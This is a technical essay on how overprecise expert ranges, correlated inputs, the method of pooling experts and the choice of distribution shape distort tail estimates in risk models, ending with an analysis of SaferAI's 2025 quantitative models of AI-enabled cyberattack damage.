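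Exceedance probabilities are even more sensitive. The threshold of 100 times the median is 3.45 standard deviations from the middle with the narrow inputs but only 1.41 with the wide ones. The height of a normal curve is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so each further standard deviation removes a larger share of the remaining probability than the one before. Inputs that are too narrow put the threshold too many standard deviations out, which can make a substantial risk look negligible.

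The mean is also sensitive to width because it depends on σ². In the example, the narrow range makes each factor's mean too low by a factor of about 3, so the mean of the product of all four is too low by a factor of 83. With eight factors, it would be too low by a factor of almost 7,000. Breaking a scenario into more factors can therefore make the mean less accurate if experts are as overprecise about each small factor as they were about the large ones.

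With the wide inputs, the mean is almost as high as the 95th percentile, and a few enormous results account for most of its value. The mean is therefore hard to estimate by simulation. The standard error of an average over 10,000 passes would be about twice the mean, and most simulations would come out too low because they would contain too few of the enormous results. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, similarly argues that when potential damage has no clear limit, a simulation in a cost-benefit study must sample very deep into the tail to be credible.

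### Uncertainty about the width itself

The calculations so far use coverage of either 90% or 50% for the experts' ranges, but an analyst rarely knows the actual coverage. If the two values are equally likely, the chance of exceeding any threshold is the average of the two columns in the table. For 100 times the median, that chance is about 4%.

No single lognormal distribution reproduces this mixture. A lognormal with the same variance on the log scale has σ = 2.49 and a 3.2% chance of exceeding 100 times the median, which is fairly close to the mixture's chance. But its chance of exceeding 1,000 times the median is 0.28%, compared with 0.85% for the mixture, and at 10,000 times the median the mixture's chance is about ten times the lognormal's.

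Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, explains this by the curvature of tail probabilities. In the example, the chance of exceeding 100 times the median can't fall below zero if the inputs are as narrow as the experts claimed, but it reaches 7.9% if they are wide. Averaging over the possible widths therefore gives a higher chance than using the average width. The effect reverses near the middle of the distribution, where averaging over the widths gives a 14% chance of exceeding 10 times the median, compared with 16% at the average width. Taleb also shows that, for a class of very heavy-tailed distributions, the far tail depends on the heaviest-tailed version the analyst considers possible, however improbable.

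The estimate of how wrong the width might be is itself uncertain. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, treat this as a series of layers. In the first layer, the true standard deviation of a normal distribution is equally likely to be σ(1 + ε) or σ(1 − ε). Each further layer multiplies it again by 1 + ε or 1 − ε. After n layers the variance is

σ² × (1 + ε²)ⁿ

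With ε = 0.1 and five layers, the variance increases by only 5%, which a check on the overall variance would barely detect. Yet a result more than three of the original standard deviations above the mean becomes 2.7 times as likely, and one more than five above becomes about 146 times as likely. Taleb and Cirillo accept that analysts have to stop adding layers somewhere, but want them to justify the stopping point in advance. The number of layers and the size of ε are themselves judgments, so the argument shows how errors about the width affect the tail, but not how large those errors are.

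Old physical measurements give some evidence of how often errors exceed the stated uncertainty. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter 1994) compared them with much more precise later ones. The 1961 value for the mass of the electron, for example, was off by 3.3 times its stated standard error. In three sets of nuclear and particle data, 15% to 30% of errors were larger than two standard errors, compared with the 5% or so that a normal curve of the stated width predicts. About 5% were larger than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the predicted share. These figures exclude errors of more than ten standard errors.

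To describe this pattern, Shlyakhter assumed that the true standard deviation is at least as large as the stated one, by a ratio that varies at random. A parameter u sets how much the ratio varies. When u is 1 or more, the chance of an error larger than x stated standard deviations, for x of about 3 or more, is approximately

exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

The probability of a large error falls much more slowly than it would under a normal curve, and a higher u means that the stated uncertainties are too narrow by more. For physical measurements, u is about 1, so a 95% range must extend 3.8 stated standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96. For forecasts of national populations and US energy use, u is about 3, which implies about a 23% chance that an error exceeds four stated standard deviations. Estimates of future AI misuse probably resemble these forecasts more than physical measurements,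 though nobody has measured u for them.

Shlyakhter applied the method to a model of children's cancer risk from benzene in soil. The model multiplies three lognormal inputs, with σ of 0.77, 0.80 and 0.67, by several fixed or better-known quantities. The three inputs have a combined σ of about 1.30, close to that of the narrow version of the four-factor example. The 95th percentile of lifetime risk is about 1.3 in a billion under the formula for a product, but close to 9 in a billion in Shlyakhter's simulation with u = 1.

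Uncertainty about the width can even make the mean harm infinite. If the logarithm of the harm has a tail like Shlyakhter's, this happens once σ × u reaches 1, because the probability of larger harms then falls too slowly to offset their size. The four-factor example passes that point when u = 1, even with the narrow inputs. A simulation would still produce a finite average, but a few of its largest draws would determine it.

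Weitzman reached a similar result for climate change. He showed that when analysts must learn the scale of a possible disaster from limited data, the expected loss of welfare can be infinite unless they cap how bad the disaster can be. Real harms are limited, for example by the size of the world's population. But if a model's mean depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap, the mean reflects that choice more than the experts' estimates. The probability of exceeding a threshold is always finite, with or without a cap.

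### Chains of probabilities

Probabilities multiply too, but the effect of narrow ranges on their product is different. If the inputs are independent, the expected product equals the product of the expected values:

E[p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[pₖ]

Independence here means that learning the true value of one probability would not change the analyst's estimate of another. The steps of an attack can still depend on each other, because each pᵢ can be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

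Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert thinks the probability of success at each is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The average is 10% per step, so the expected probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If the expert should have said 1% or 19%, the expected probability is still 0.1%, because the wider range has the same 10% average at each step.

The spread around that figure does change. With the narrow inputs, the chain's probability lies between 0.0125% and 0.34%. With the wide ones, it lies between 0.0001% and 0.69%, and there is a one-in-eight chance that it exceeds 0.5%. If a decision depends only on the chance of a single event, only the 0.1% matters. But the narrow inputs would support a developer's claim to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.5%, and the wide ones would not.

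Nuclear analysts rely on this rule. According to EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from the US power industry's research institute, running a reactor model on the means of independent inputs gives the mean of the result. This is convenient because the NRC compares mean values with its limits. EPRI adds that when several inputs rest on the same data, they are no longer independent and the true mean is higher than the calculated one.

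The rule requires means, but experts usually give best guesses, which may be closer to medians or most likely values. Suppose the median for each of three steps is 10%. In a narrow distribution, the probability is 5%, 10% or 20%, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter. In a wide one it is 2%, 10% or 50%, with the same chances. The mean is 11.25% in the first case and 18% in the second. For comparison, suppose each step is likely to succeed, with a median of 90%. The narrow distribution has values of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the wide one 40%, 90% and 99%. The expected probability of completing all three steps is then:

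| Median for each step | Medians only | Narrow distributions | Wide distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.58% |
| 90% | 73% | 70% | 51% |

Narrow ranges understate the risk when steps are unlikely to succeed, because the true probability can be far higher than the best guess but only slightly lower. They overstate it when steps are likely to succeed, because most of the room for error is then below the best guess. In some of SaferAI's ransomware estimates, the range extends further below the best guess than above it. Murray and colleagues, for example, give collecting files a 90% chance of success, with a range of 75% to 95%.

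The same rule holds when any one of several routes is enough for success, an arrangement engineers call an OR-gate. If two independent routes each have an expected 10% chance of success, the expected chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, however wide the distributions are. If 10% is instead the median and each route has the wide distribution above, the expected chance is 33%.

The rule also explains why the mean rises in the four-factor example. Widening a lognormal around a fixed median raises its mean, so widening the factors raises the product of their means, which is the mean of the product.

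### When narrow ranges overstate the risk

Narrow ranges can also exaggerate the chance that something happens at least once. Murray and colleagues want their model to estimate the probability of at least one successful incident in a year. If attackers make 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the analyst instead considers success rates of 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely, the average rate is still 1% and the expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one falls to 47%. It falls because the lower rate leaves most years with no successes, and the higher rate mostly adds second and third successes in years that would have had one anyway.

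*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an extreme example of how narrow inputs shrink the tail, from the question of why we see no sign of other civilizations. In its simplified example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 expected occurrences and practically no chance of being empty (about 4 in 10⁴⁴). When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number was still 100, but it came partly from galaxies with very many civilizations.

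An empty galaxy is plausible here because all the stars share the same unknown factors. If each star had its own independently drawn probability, an empty galaxy would again be almost impossible. Similarly, the result of an AI risk model depends on whether the analyst's uncertainty is about attackers in general or varies independently from one attempt to the next.

The 95th percentile can also be too high if the expert's central figure is a mean. Britton and colleagues show this with a component that fails 50 times per million hours. They compare 90% ranges that extend a factor of 3 and a factor of 9 on either side of the median:

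| What the 50 represents | Median, factor of 3 | Median, factor of 9 | 95th percentile, factor of 3 | 95th percentile, factor of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 20 | 120 | 184 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 150 | 450 |

If the 50 is a mean, widening the distribution lowers the median, so the 95th percentile rises much less, and in very wide distributions it falls. If the mean in the four-factor example stays fixed while the coverage of the ranges drops from 90% to 50%, the 95th percentile falls from 3.7 to 1.05 times the mean, so the narrow version overstates it. The narrow version still understates the far tail, but the chance of exceeding the original threshold rises by a factor of 10 (from 0.03% to 0.28%) instead of 280.

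An analyst has to find out whether an expert's central figure is a mean, a median or a most likely value. Britton and colleagues report that engineers are mostly used to the normal curve, where the three are the same, and have little experience with distributions where they differ. In a hypothetical comparison of two spacecraft designs, they found that the choice among the three could determine which design looked safer.

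## How dependence, pooling and distribution shape alter the tail

The four-factor example assumed independent factors, a single expert for each range and lognormal distributions. Each of these is a modeling choice that can matter as much as the width of the ranges. For instance, a moderate correlation between the factors raises the product's 95th percentile from 9 to 32 times the median, even though every range stays the same.

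### Errors that inputs share

Suppose a panel of experts believes that AI systems lose track of long tasks. That belief lowers their estimates of how often attackers with AI will write working malware, evade detection and move through a network, and perhaps of how many people will attempt an attack. If the belief is wrong, all these estimates are too low. Asking for conditional probabilities doesn't remove the problem, because experts can still make the same mistake about every step.

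Apostolakis and Kaplan described this problem for reactor models in 1981. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain it using two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Analysts are unsure how often this type of valve fails, but they estimate both valves from the same data, so whatever the true probability is, it applies to both. Each pass of the simulation should therefore draw one value and use it for both valves. If X is the unknown failure probability, the expected chance that both fail is

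E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X)

If two valves have the same uncertain failure probability and otherwise fail independently, the average chance that both fail is the square of the average probability plus the variance of that probability. Drawing a separate probability for each valve leaves out the variance. With Apostolakis and Kaplan's data, the average failure probability is 0.15%, so separate draws give a 2.3-in-a-million chance that both valves fail. Using the same draw for both gives 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Separate draws also understate the variance of the result by a factor of about 50.

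This differs from a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a flood, disables both valves. Drouin and colleagues stress that modeling one kind of dependence does not account for the other. They also warn about screening, in which reactor analysts discard combinations of failures whose estimated frequency is below a cutoff. An analyst who treats the inputs as independent when calculating those frequencies may discard combinations that belong in the model. AI modelers who drop unlikely scenarios early could make the same mistake.

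Suppose an attack has two steps, and each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. If the two chances are independent, the expected chance of completing both steps is 10% × 10% = 1%. If the two chances are always equal, the chance of completing both steps is 0.01% half the time and 3.61% the other half, which averages 1.81%.

The width of the ranges now affects the expected probability, which it did not do for independent inputs. Suppose the experts were overprecise and said 5% or 15%:

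| Each step's chance of success | Independent | Moving together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 15% | 1% | 1.25% |
| 1% or 19% | 1% | 1.81% |

An analyst who widens the ranges but keeps the independence assumption still gets 1%, while one who adds dependence but keeps the narrow ranges gets 1.25%. Each error therefore makes the other harder to detect, and their combined effect grows with the number of steps. For three steps, the estimate is 0.1% under independence and 0.34% with wide ranges and dependence.

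Dependence can also lower the risk. If either of the two steps is enough on its own, positive dependence slightly reduces the expected chance that at least one works, from 19% to 18.2%. Inputs can also move in opposite directions. If AI attracts many unskilled attackers, the number of attempts may rise while the success rate falls. In the two-step attack, if one step always has a 19% chance of success when the other has a 1% chance, the expected chance of completing both is only 0.19%.

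### The four factors with correlation

For n lognormal factors that each have a standard deviation s on the log scale, and a correlation ρ between the logarithms of every pair, the variance of the product's logarithm is

σ² = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With four factors and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times what it would be under independence. The median doesn't change. The table gives the 95th percentile and the mean as multiples of the median:

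| Coverage of the experts' 90% ranges | Correlation | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance of exceeding 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 9 | 2.4 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 32 | 9.3 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 212 | about 200 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 0.5 | about 4,800 | about 580,000 | 19% |

Accounting for correlation multiplies σ by 1.6, and correcting for overprecision of this size multiplies it by 2.4. If both are present and the model ignores them, its σ is almost four times too small. The mean in the last row is so large that it reflects the lognormal's unlimited tail more than any real harm.

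Reactor analysts often find that shared knowledge matters little. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) cites industry guidance that many full plant models gave nearly the same mean whether or not they accounted for it. Choi gives two reasons. Many different kinds of failure contribute to the risk of core damage, so few combinations of failures contain several components judged from the same data, and records from the plant itself reduce the sharing further. Neither reason applies well to AI misuse models, because they have few inputs, most of which depend on what the AI system can do, and little separate data for each step.

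### Why most AI models assume independence

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that parameters are independent, which is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten, and there is hardly any data for estimating them. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the correlations can defeat the purpose of adding them to a model.

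Murray and colleagues considered modeling correlations directly but decided against it for simplicity. They acknowledge that their model doesn't, for example, link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably attack if success were more likely. SaferAI's application of the method, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), points out that the benchmark scores capture some of the dependence between steps, since a more capable AI system can raise the estimates for all of them. This accounts for differences between AI systems, but not for the possibility that experts misjudge what a given score means outside the test, which could affect every step at once.

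An analyst can include such an error by adding a shared parent variable, such as how useful the AI system is in real attacks. Each pass draws the parent first and then draws every step given its value. In the two-step example, the parent would be "weak" or "strong", with a 1% chance at each step if weak and 19% if strong. For the lognormal factors, a parent that accounts for half of each factor's variance produces a correlation of 0.5. The analyst then judges one common influence instead of six separate correlations.

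A copula is a function that describes how inputs vary together, separately from each input's own distribution. It is useful when analysts expect inputs to move together but can't name the cause. To use the most common kind, the Gaussian copula, an analyst draws a set of correlated normal values, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding input's distribution. This correlates the inputs without changing the experts' ranges.

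The choice of copula also affects the tail. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, when one input is above its 95th percentile, a second input is above its own 95th percentile about 24% of the time. At the 99th percentile, this falls to about 13%, and it keeps falling further into the tail. Other copulas make joint extremes more common, and expert estimates rarely give any basis for choosing between them.

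Analysts can also calculate bounds without choosing a copula. In the two-step example, every possible dependence gives an expected probability between 0.19% and 1.81%. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends this idea to models with many inputs by searching over all joint distributions that fit what is known about each input. In its example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

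Bounds that assume nothing about dependence can be too wide to use. For a pressure tank, *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) puts the probability of failure between 3 and 4 in 100,000 if the components are independent, and between 2.5 and 19 in 100,000 if nothing is known about their dependence. In a second version, which uses bounds on whole distributions as inputs, the probability of failure could be anywhere from 0 to 1 when nothing was assumed about dependence.

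### Pooling experts who disagree

With several experts, the analyst has to combine their answers, and some methods discard the disagreement. Suppose expert A thinks there are about 10 capable attackers, with a 90% range from 3 to 30, and expert B thinks there are about 1,000, with a range from 333 to 3,000. Both use lognormal distributions. Three ways of pooling them with equal weights give these results:

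| Method | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance of more than 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the distributions | 4 | 100 | 2,350 | 631 | 7.5% |
| Average the percentiles | 168 | 505 | 1,515 | 631 | 2.0% |
| Pool geometrically | 33 | 100 | 300 | 125 | 0.0004% |

Averaging the experts' distributions treats them as competing accounts of the world, either of which may be right. The pooled variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance between their means, so it reflects their disagreement. A simulation can do this by picking an expert at random for each pass and sampling from that expert's distribution.

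Averaging the percentiles means taking the midpoint of the two experts' 5th percentiles, of their 95th percentiles, and so on. This gives the same mean but leaves out most of the disagreement, and the pooled 90% range excludes everything expert A thought likely. The geometric method multiplies the two probability densities, takes the square root and rescales the result. In relative terms, its range is only as wide as each expert's own, and it lies almost entirely between their ranges, where neither thought the answer was.

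For a single probability, geometric pooling averages odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

If expert A gives a step a 1% chance and expert B gives it 19%, the ordinary average is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.6%. An advantage of the geometric method over ordinary averaging is that, if both experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strongly it counts, analysts get the same answer whether they pool before or after the update.

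The weakness of geometric averaging is that one expert who is overprecise near zero can pull the combined estimate close to zero. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. The ordinary average of these two medians is 0.01%, while the geometric average is 0.0014%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric average zero.

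The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. If experts A and B give those same chances for both steps of an attack, averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 1%. Multiplying each expert's own figures and then averaging gives 1.81%, as in the example with a shared parent. Murray and colleagues use the second order for human experts, since each pass of their simulation takes all its inputs from one person. The simulation therefore includes the dependence that comes from one expert being more pessimistic than another throughout, but not dependence among a single expert's own errors, which are still drawn separately for each input.

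None of these methods reliably corrects overprecision. If the experts are well calibrated, averaging their distributions tends to give a range that is too wide. If they are overprecise and disagree, the disagreement makes up for some of the missing width, which can hide the problem. If they are overprecise and agree, the pooled range is as narrow as theirs. The last case is a particular concern for LLM estimators. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, five expert personas played by the same language model differed less from one another than the human experts did. Because the personas share a model, their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

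### Group discussion

Suppose experts A and B now discuss their estimates and both settle on 100 attackers, each keeping a range that extends a factor of three either way. The 90% range of their averaged distributions was 4 to 2,350 before the discussion and is 33 to 300 after it. The chance of more than 2,000 attackers falls from 7.5% to 0.0004%. If neither expert offered any evidence, the model's tail has almost disappeared even though the group knows no more than before.

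Sometimes the narrowing is justified. One expert may know of data that the other hasn't seen, or the two may discover that they understood "capable attacker" differently. The Delphi method, a multi-round survey with anonymous feedback, is designed to limit groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities, as Touzet and colleagues explain. But anonymous experts can still move toward the group's average just because it is the average.

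An expert who learns that well-informed colleagues disagree with her usually has a reason to widen her range, even if she keeps her best guess. SaferAI tested whether experts' ranges reflected this disagreement by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between her best guesses and the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were far from the group without giving noticeably wider ranges. This doesn't show that they were wrong, since the whole group could be far from the truth. Analysts can run the model on the estimates from before and after the experts' discussion and ask what evidence accounts for any large difference in the tail.

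### The shape of the distribution

A 5th and a 95th percentile don't determine a distribution. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that the harm from an attack would be between $1 million and $9 million, and thinks about $2 million is most likely. The table compares four distributions with those two percentiles. The triangular distribution has a maximum, like the PERT, but rises to and falls from its peak in straight lines. The lognormal and the Pareto have no maximum. The Pareto is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding an amount falls by a constant factor (here, 2.5) each time the amount doubles. Its most likely value is always its minimum, so it can't match the expert's best guess.

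| Distribution | Maximum | 99.9th percentile | Chance above $18 million | Chance above $90 million | Share of expected harm from outcomes above $9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | $11.3 million | $11.0 million | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| PERT | $16.3 million | $13.3 million | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Lognormal | None | $23.6 million | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 16% |
| Pareto | None | $167 million | 2.0% | 0.2% | 47% |

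All four distributions put 5% of the probability above the expert's high value, but they differ greatly in how far above that value they extend. If the analyst chooses the triangular or PERT distribution, harm of twice the high value becomes impossible in the model, even though the expert never said it was.

The means differ much less, from $3.7 million to $4.4 million. The two bounded distributions have the highest means because they put more probability in the upper part of the expert's range. Checking only the mean would therefore not reveal the difference in the tail.

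Bounded distributions cause a larger error if the analyst treats the expert's low and high values as the minimum and maximum. A PERT distribution from $1 million to $9 million that peaks at $2 million has no probability above $9 million, and its 95th percentile is only $5.5 million. Its mean is $3 million instead of $4.2 million. Murray and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the minimum and maximum until the curve fits the expert's percentiles.

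A bounded family makes more sense for probabilities, but the beta distribution also has a thin tail when the probability is small. A beta distribution with a 5th percentile of 0.9% and a 95th percentile of 11.6% has a 0.04% chance of exceeding twice its 95th percentile. A lognormal with the same percentiles has about a 0.5% chance.

A heavy-tailed distribution isn't necessarily cautious or correct. The expert's answers fit the lognormal about as well as the PERT, and they contain no information about the 99.9th percentile. Some quantities have a limit, such as the number of hospitals in a country or the value of the data on a company's machines, and a curve that extends past it includes impossible outcomes. For total losses from a cyberattack that can spread, the limit may be far above anything the expert had in mind, and a curve ending at $16 million would then exclude the outcomes a catastrophe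 model is meant to cover.

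## What happened in a set of AI cyber risk models

In December 2025, SaferAI published the fullest set of quantitative AI risk models so far, and it contains several of the errors described above. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the expected yearly damage with and without AI in nine scenarios, from an amateur redirecting company invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. In two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the damage, partly because language models had given ranges that were too narrow.

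### From attack steps to yearly damage

SaferAI divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories. For criminals holding small companies to ransom, the best guesses without AI are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplied together, these give about $102 million in damage a year.

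The baseline figure of 200 attempts depends heavily on judgment. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400, and SaferAI settled on 200, with a 5th percentile of 75 and a 95th percentile of 500. That 95th percentile is only a little above the highest of the three calculations. Published statistics were little help, since one count of ransomware attempts implies 160,000 a year for each criminal, presumably because it includes every phishing email or scan. SaferAI also checked the ransom income that its figures imply. Scaled up to the whole industry, it comes to about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. This comparison supports the center of the estimate but doesn't test the width of the ranges.

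SaferAI uses two benchmarks to describe how capable an AI system is. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, which SaferAI ranks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. The risk models represent an AI system by the hardest task it can solve on each benchmark. SaferAI reports results for the best systems of October 2025, which it calls state of the art, and for a hypothetical "saturated" system that can reliably do all the tasks.

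Real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The simulation uses that fixed level, although it could have drawn one from a distribution, so uncertainty about the AI's capability adds nothing to the spread of the results.

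Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached estimated AI's effect on the small-company ransomware scenario. Each had to give 50 sets of answers (ten inputs at five levels of AI capability) in each of two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. SaferAI used LLM estimators for the other eight scenarios, and also for this one as a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts with different backgrounds and gave only one round of estimates, because a second round had not significantly changed their quality. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

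The beta and PERT fits are approximate. For one step, SaferAI's 95th percentile was 100%, which no beta distribution can match because 5% of the probability would have to lie above 100%. The fitted 95th percentile is 97%.

With the LLM estimators' figures for state-of-the-art AI, the most likely values of the nine uncertain technical steps multiply to about 11%. In the simulation, the most likely value for the chance of a successful attack is only 1.6%, with a 90% range from 0.4% to 15%. The simulated figure is lower because several steps have ranges that extend far below their most likely value, and one low draw is enough to bring down the whole product.

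### Agreement among the human experts

An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily a panel can agree on an uncertainty range that is too wide or too narrow. It looked at a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware, with a 25% chance of success without AI. Experts estimated how AI would change that chance, using five Cybench tasks of rising difficulty. They discussed each task for five minutes before revising their answers. They put the chance at 30% to 35% for the AI systems of the time and at 40% to 65% for a system that saturated Cybench.

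The experts worked in two groups with the same materials. On the fourth task, the three experts in one group first estimated 40%, 55% and 60%, and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. Two experts in the other group first estimated 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%. The group with higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a system that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The group with lower estimates thought that solving neat puzzles was weak evidence that a system could help with the messy work of developing real malware.

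An analyst who ran only one of these groups would have seen experts in close agreement, and might have entered a range that excluded the other group's answer. The pilot had only five experts, too few to estimate how often this happens. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but didn't settle the most important disagreement, which was whether the benchmark is informative about real attacks.

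In the full study, experts gave ranges as well as best guesses. SaferAI checked the ranges by correlating their width with the expert's distance from the group's average, and the correlation averaged 0.38. This is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the widths, so an expert who cut every range in half would get the same score. The check can therefore detect inconsistent ranges, but not ranges that are all too narrow.

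The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. SaferAI suggests this partly reflects real uncertainty about more capable AI, but notes that probabilities have less room to vary because they can't exceed 100%.

Some of the experts' answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account, and another expert gave the same estimates for every task on a benchmark. Each simulation pass uses one expert's answers, so each of the nine experts supplies about 11% of the passes. One expert whose estimates are much higher than the others' can therefore determine the 95th percentile of the result.

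### LLM estimators compared with experts

The LLM estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

Differences of that size compound because the model multiplies its three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage). If two of them are 70% too low, the product is too low by a factor of 11, and if all three are, by a factor of 37. In the simulations, the human experts' estimates produced much larger increases in total risk than the LLM estimators', in some cases more than ten times as large.

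The results for state-of-the-art AI aren't quite comparable, because the human experts gave estimates for fewer capability levels. Their results are for an AI system that could solve Cybench tasks up to one that took the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the LLM estimators' results are for a system that could solve one that took 43 minutes. The experts therefore predicted a larger increase in risk from a system that was weaker on Cybench.

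Nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth. The agreement on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts and the LLM estimators both started from SaferAI's baseline values. If both stayed close to those values, they would agree whether or not the values were right.

The LLM estimators sometimes predicted less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve all the easier tasks too. SaferAI suggests that the estimators may have been responding to how relevant the task was to the attack step, or that its own difficulty ranking may be wrong. If relevance is the reason, the estimates depend partly on which task the prompt describes.

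Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue in *Scalable Delphi* that LLM panels would make elicitation cheap enough to use widely if the models' forecasting skill carries over to structured risk estimates. SaferAI's comparison gives some evidence that it does for probabilities, but much less for quantities, which account for most of the potential for very large harm.

### How AI came to lower the risk

State-of-the-art AI reduced the expected damage in two scenarios: ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. SaferAI believes two causes together produced this result.

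One is operational friction. The LLM estimators wrote that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and get in their way, but that a top state team could limit the problem. They therefore made only small reductions, but these compound when a model multiplies many inputs. Taking 5% off each of ten inputs lowers the result by about 40%. The friction could be real, although attackers could also stop using a tool that slowed them down.

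The other cause is the width of the ranges. SaferAI gave the LLM estimators its baseline ranges, some of which were wide and lopsided. The estimators often replied with much narrower, more symmetric ranges. When a baseline range has a long upper end, cutting it off lowers the mean, even if the best guess goes up. An invented quantity shows how this works with PERT distributions:

| | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Mean |
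|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 100 | 500 | 153 |
| With AI, narrower range | 60 | 110 | 200 | 117 |
| With AI, baseline range scaled up by 10% | 22 | 110 | 550 | 169 |

The estimator thinks that AI raises the most likely value by 10%, but the mean falls by 24%. If the means for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage all fell by 24%, the expected yearly damage would fall by 56%. Scaling up the whole baseline range by 10% for each of the three would instead have raised the expected yearly damage by 33%.

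A quantity's range should usually not get narrower when attackers gain access to AI. The number of attackers when AI is available is the number without it multiplied by the effect of AI, and both are uncertain. If the two are independent, their variances on the log scale add, so the range with AI should be at least as wide, in proportional terms, as the range without it. Probabilities can be an exception, because when AI makes a step almost certain to succeed, the step's probability has little room left to vary.

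The ratio of the mean with AI to the baseline mean was too low because the estimates with AI often lost the long upper ends that the baseline ranges kept. If both sets of ranges had been too narrow to the same degree, both means would have been too low by a similar factor, and the ratio would have been roughly right.

SaferAI doesn't estimate how much of the fall comes from friction and how much from narrowing. It could find out by rerunning the two scenarios with the LLM estimators' best guesses and the baseline's relative widths. Any remaining fall would come from friction.

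The LLM estimators didn't narrow every range. In the small-company ransomware scenario, most of their 90% ranges, pooled across the five personas, were at least as wide as the baseline:

| Input | Without AI | State-of-the-art AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 25–90% | 18–93% | 25–92% |
| Chance of running code | 20–90% | 10–92% | 23–90% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 25–90% | 18–95% | 26–95% |
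| Attempts per group per year | 75–500 | 71–588 | 72–712 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.3–1.5 million | $0.28–1.84 million | $0.38–1.53 million |

Pooling widens the ranges by adding the differences between personas, so each persona's own ranges may have been narrower. Even so, the table shows that checking one scenario would not have revealed the problem in the others.

Narrowing may also have affected scenarios where the total risk went up. SaferAI found the same pattern in individual inputs for three other scenarios (data theft, selling access to hacked companies, and attacks that knock websites offline), but increases elsewhere generally outweighed it. Where narrowing lowered those inputs, the reported increases in risk are too small.

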